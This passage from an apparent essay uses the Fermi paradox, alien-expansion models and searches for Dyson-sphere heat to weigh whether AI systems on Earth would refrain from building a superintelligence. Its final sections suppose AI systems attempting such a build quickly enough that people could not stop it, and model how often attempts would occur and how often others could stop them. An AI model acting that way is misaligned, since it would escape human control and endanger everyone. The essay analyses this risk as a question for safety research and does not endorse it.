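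Using their own estimates of the uncertainties, Sandberg and colleagues calculated a 52% probability that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% probability that we are alone in the observable universe, before considering the silence. Taking the silence into account raised these figures to 53% to 99.6% for the galaxy and 39% to 85% for the observable universe, depending on which observations they used. Their estimates rest mainly on enormous uncertainty about how easily life begins, which is a matter of judgement. But even with the most optimistic published figure for every other factor, the chance of being alone in the galaxy was 41%. A prior of about 50% for rarity therefore seems reasonable, and on that prior we don't need a universal reason to explain the silence.

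### Expanding civilisations that we can't see yet

The calculation also assumed that we would almost certainly notice expanding civilisations. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes how we might not. Suppose civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light and prevent new ones from arising in the space they control. The light that shows a civilisation expanding then travels only a little ahead of its frontier, so the civilisation already controls most of the places from which anyone could see it. Newcomers like us therefore mostly arise where the sky still looks empty.

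In this model, expanding civilisations now control 40–50% of the universe, and we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Hanson and colleagues calculate that quiet civilisations would have to outnumber expanding ones by more than 10,000 to 1 before we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy. So at least 99.99% of civilisations could stay small, by choice or because they died out, while the rest took almost half of the universe.

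The model assumes that all these civilisations expand at the same speed and that our own date is typical of when they begin, so its figures are speculative. But if it might be right, silence is less surprising without a universal reason. If we put the chance of silence under the third hypothesis at 20% instead of nearly zero and keep the original priors, the probability of a universal reason rises from 1% to only 1.6%.

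### What astronomers have looked for

A civilisation that collects starlight must eventually release the energy as heat, which telescopes can detect as infrared light. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) looked for this heat in 129 nearby galaxies. Dust also glows in the infrared, so the team modelled each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole together and checked whether adding solar collectors improved the fit. They tested the method by adding artificial signals to the data. In galaxies that form few new stars, it could detect collectors that caught as little as 4–5% of the starlight.

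The light from all 129 galaxies could be explained without collectors. Curtis and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have collectors catching a quarter of their starlight. This limit is useful, but it allows far more exceptions than the claim does. If 1% of galaxies had such collectors, a perfect search of 129 would find none about 27% of the time.

Other searches cover more galaxies but look for more extreme technology. Curtis and colleagues describe one by Brian Lacki, who found no completely enclosed galaxy among roughly three million. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) concludes that at most one in a million moderately large galaxies produces radio signals comparable in power to a whole galaxy. That limit doesn't apply to civilisations that broadcast with much less power.

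Closer to home, Project Hephaistos searched about five million stars and picked out a few that gave off more infrared light than expected, possibly from collectors around them. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined two of these, D and E, with the James Webb Space Telescope and found that the extra light came from a distant galaxy almost directly behind each star.

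*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) checked nine candidates against older data. It found significant contamination in B and C, weaker signs of it in three others, and no obvious sign in D, E, F and I. But D and E turned out to have galaxies behind them, so the lack of an obvious sign in F and I is only weak evidence that they are artificial.

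All these searches look for civilisations that use a lot of energy or are otherwise conspicuous. Ivliev argues that the silence is evidence against such civilisations but doesn't rule out machines spreading quietly. Armstrong and Sandberg think that taking over the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly, and that we would probably not notice a single star surrounded by collectors in a distant galaxy. We therefore can't conclude from the silence that no civilisation has spread beyond its home.

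### Does one builder of superintelligence matter as much?

In space, a single exception matters because its probes multiply and everyone else may be too far away to stop it in time. An AI system that built a superintelligence on Earth might be just as hard to stop if that superintelligence became powerful within days. If progress were slower, people or other AI systems could notice the attempt and shut it down, or at least keep up.

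Suppose 20 AI systems are each able to build a superintelligence, and each decides once a year whether to try. If each has a 99% chance of refraining each time, independently of the others, the chance that nobody tries is 82% in the first year but only 13% over ten years. If others could stop nine attempts out of ten, the chance that nobody succeeds in ten years would return to 82%. Civilisations that can't see each other couldn't stop each other's attempts in this way.

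Salib's more modest prediction, that fear of successors would slow AI progress, could survive some exceptions. If nine systems in ten refused to help build a successor, progress might slow for a while. But developers would have a strong incentive to use the tenth system and make more like it, so systems willing to help could soon become the norm. Hanson and colleagues argue similarly that where new territory helps its holders multiply, selection favours those who take it, almost regardless of individual motives.

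Distant exceptions matter less to us. A superintelligence in another galaxy can affect the Earth only if it, or something it builds, expands here or sends something here. For safety on Earth, we mainly need to count the systems here that could build a superintelligence.

A prediction that nobody on Earth will build a superintelligence passes this test if attempts are so rare, or others are so likely to stop them, that we should expect none to succeed. If it passes only because others would stop the attempts, it depends on their power to do so, and it can hold even if the would-be builders share no reason to refrain.
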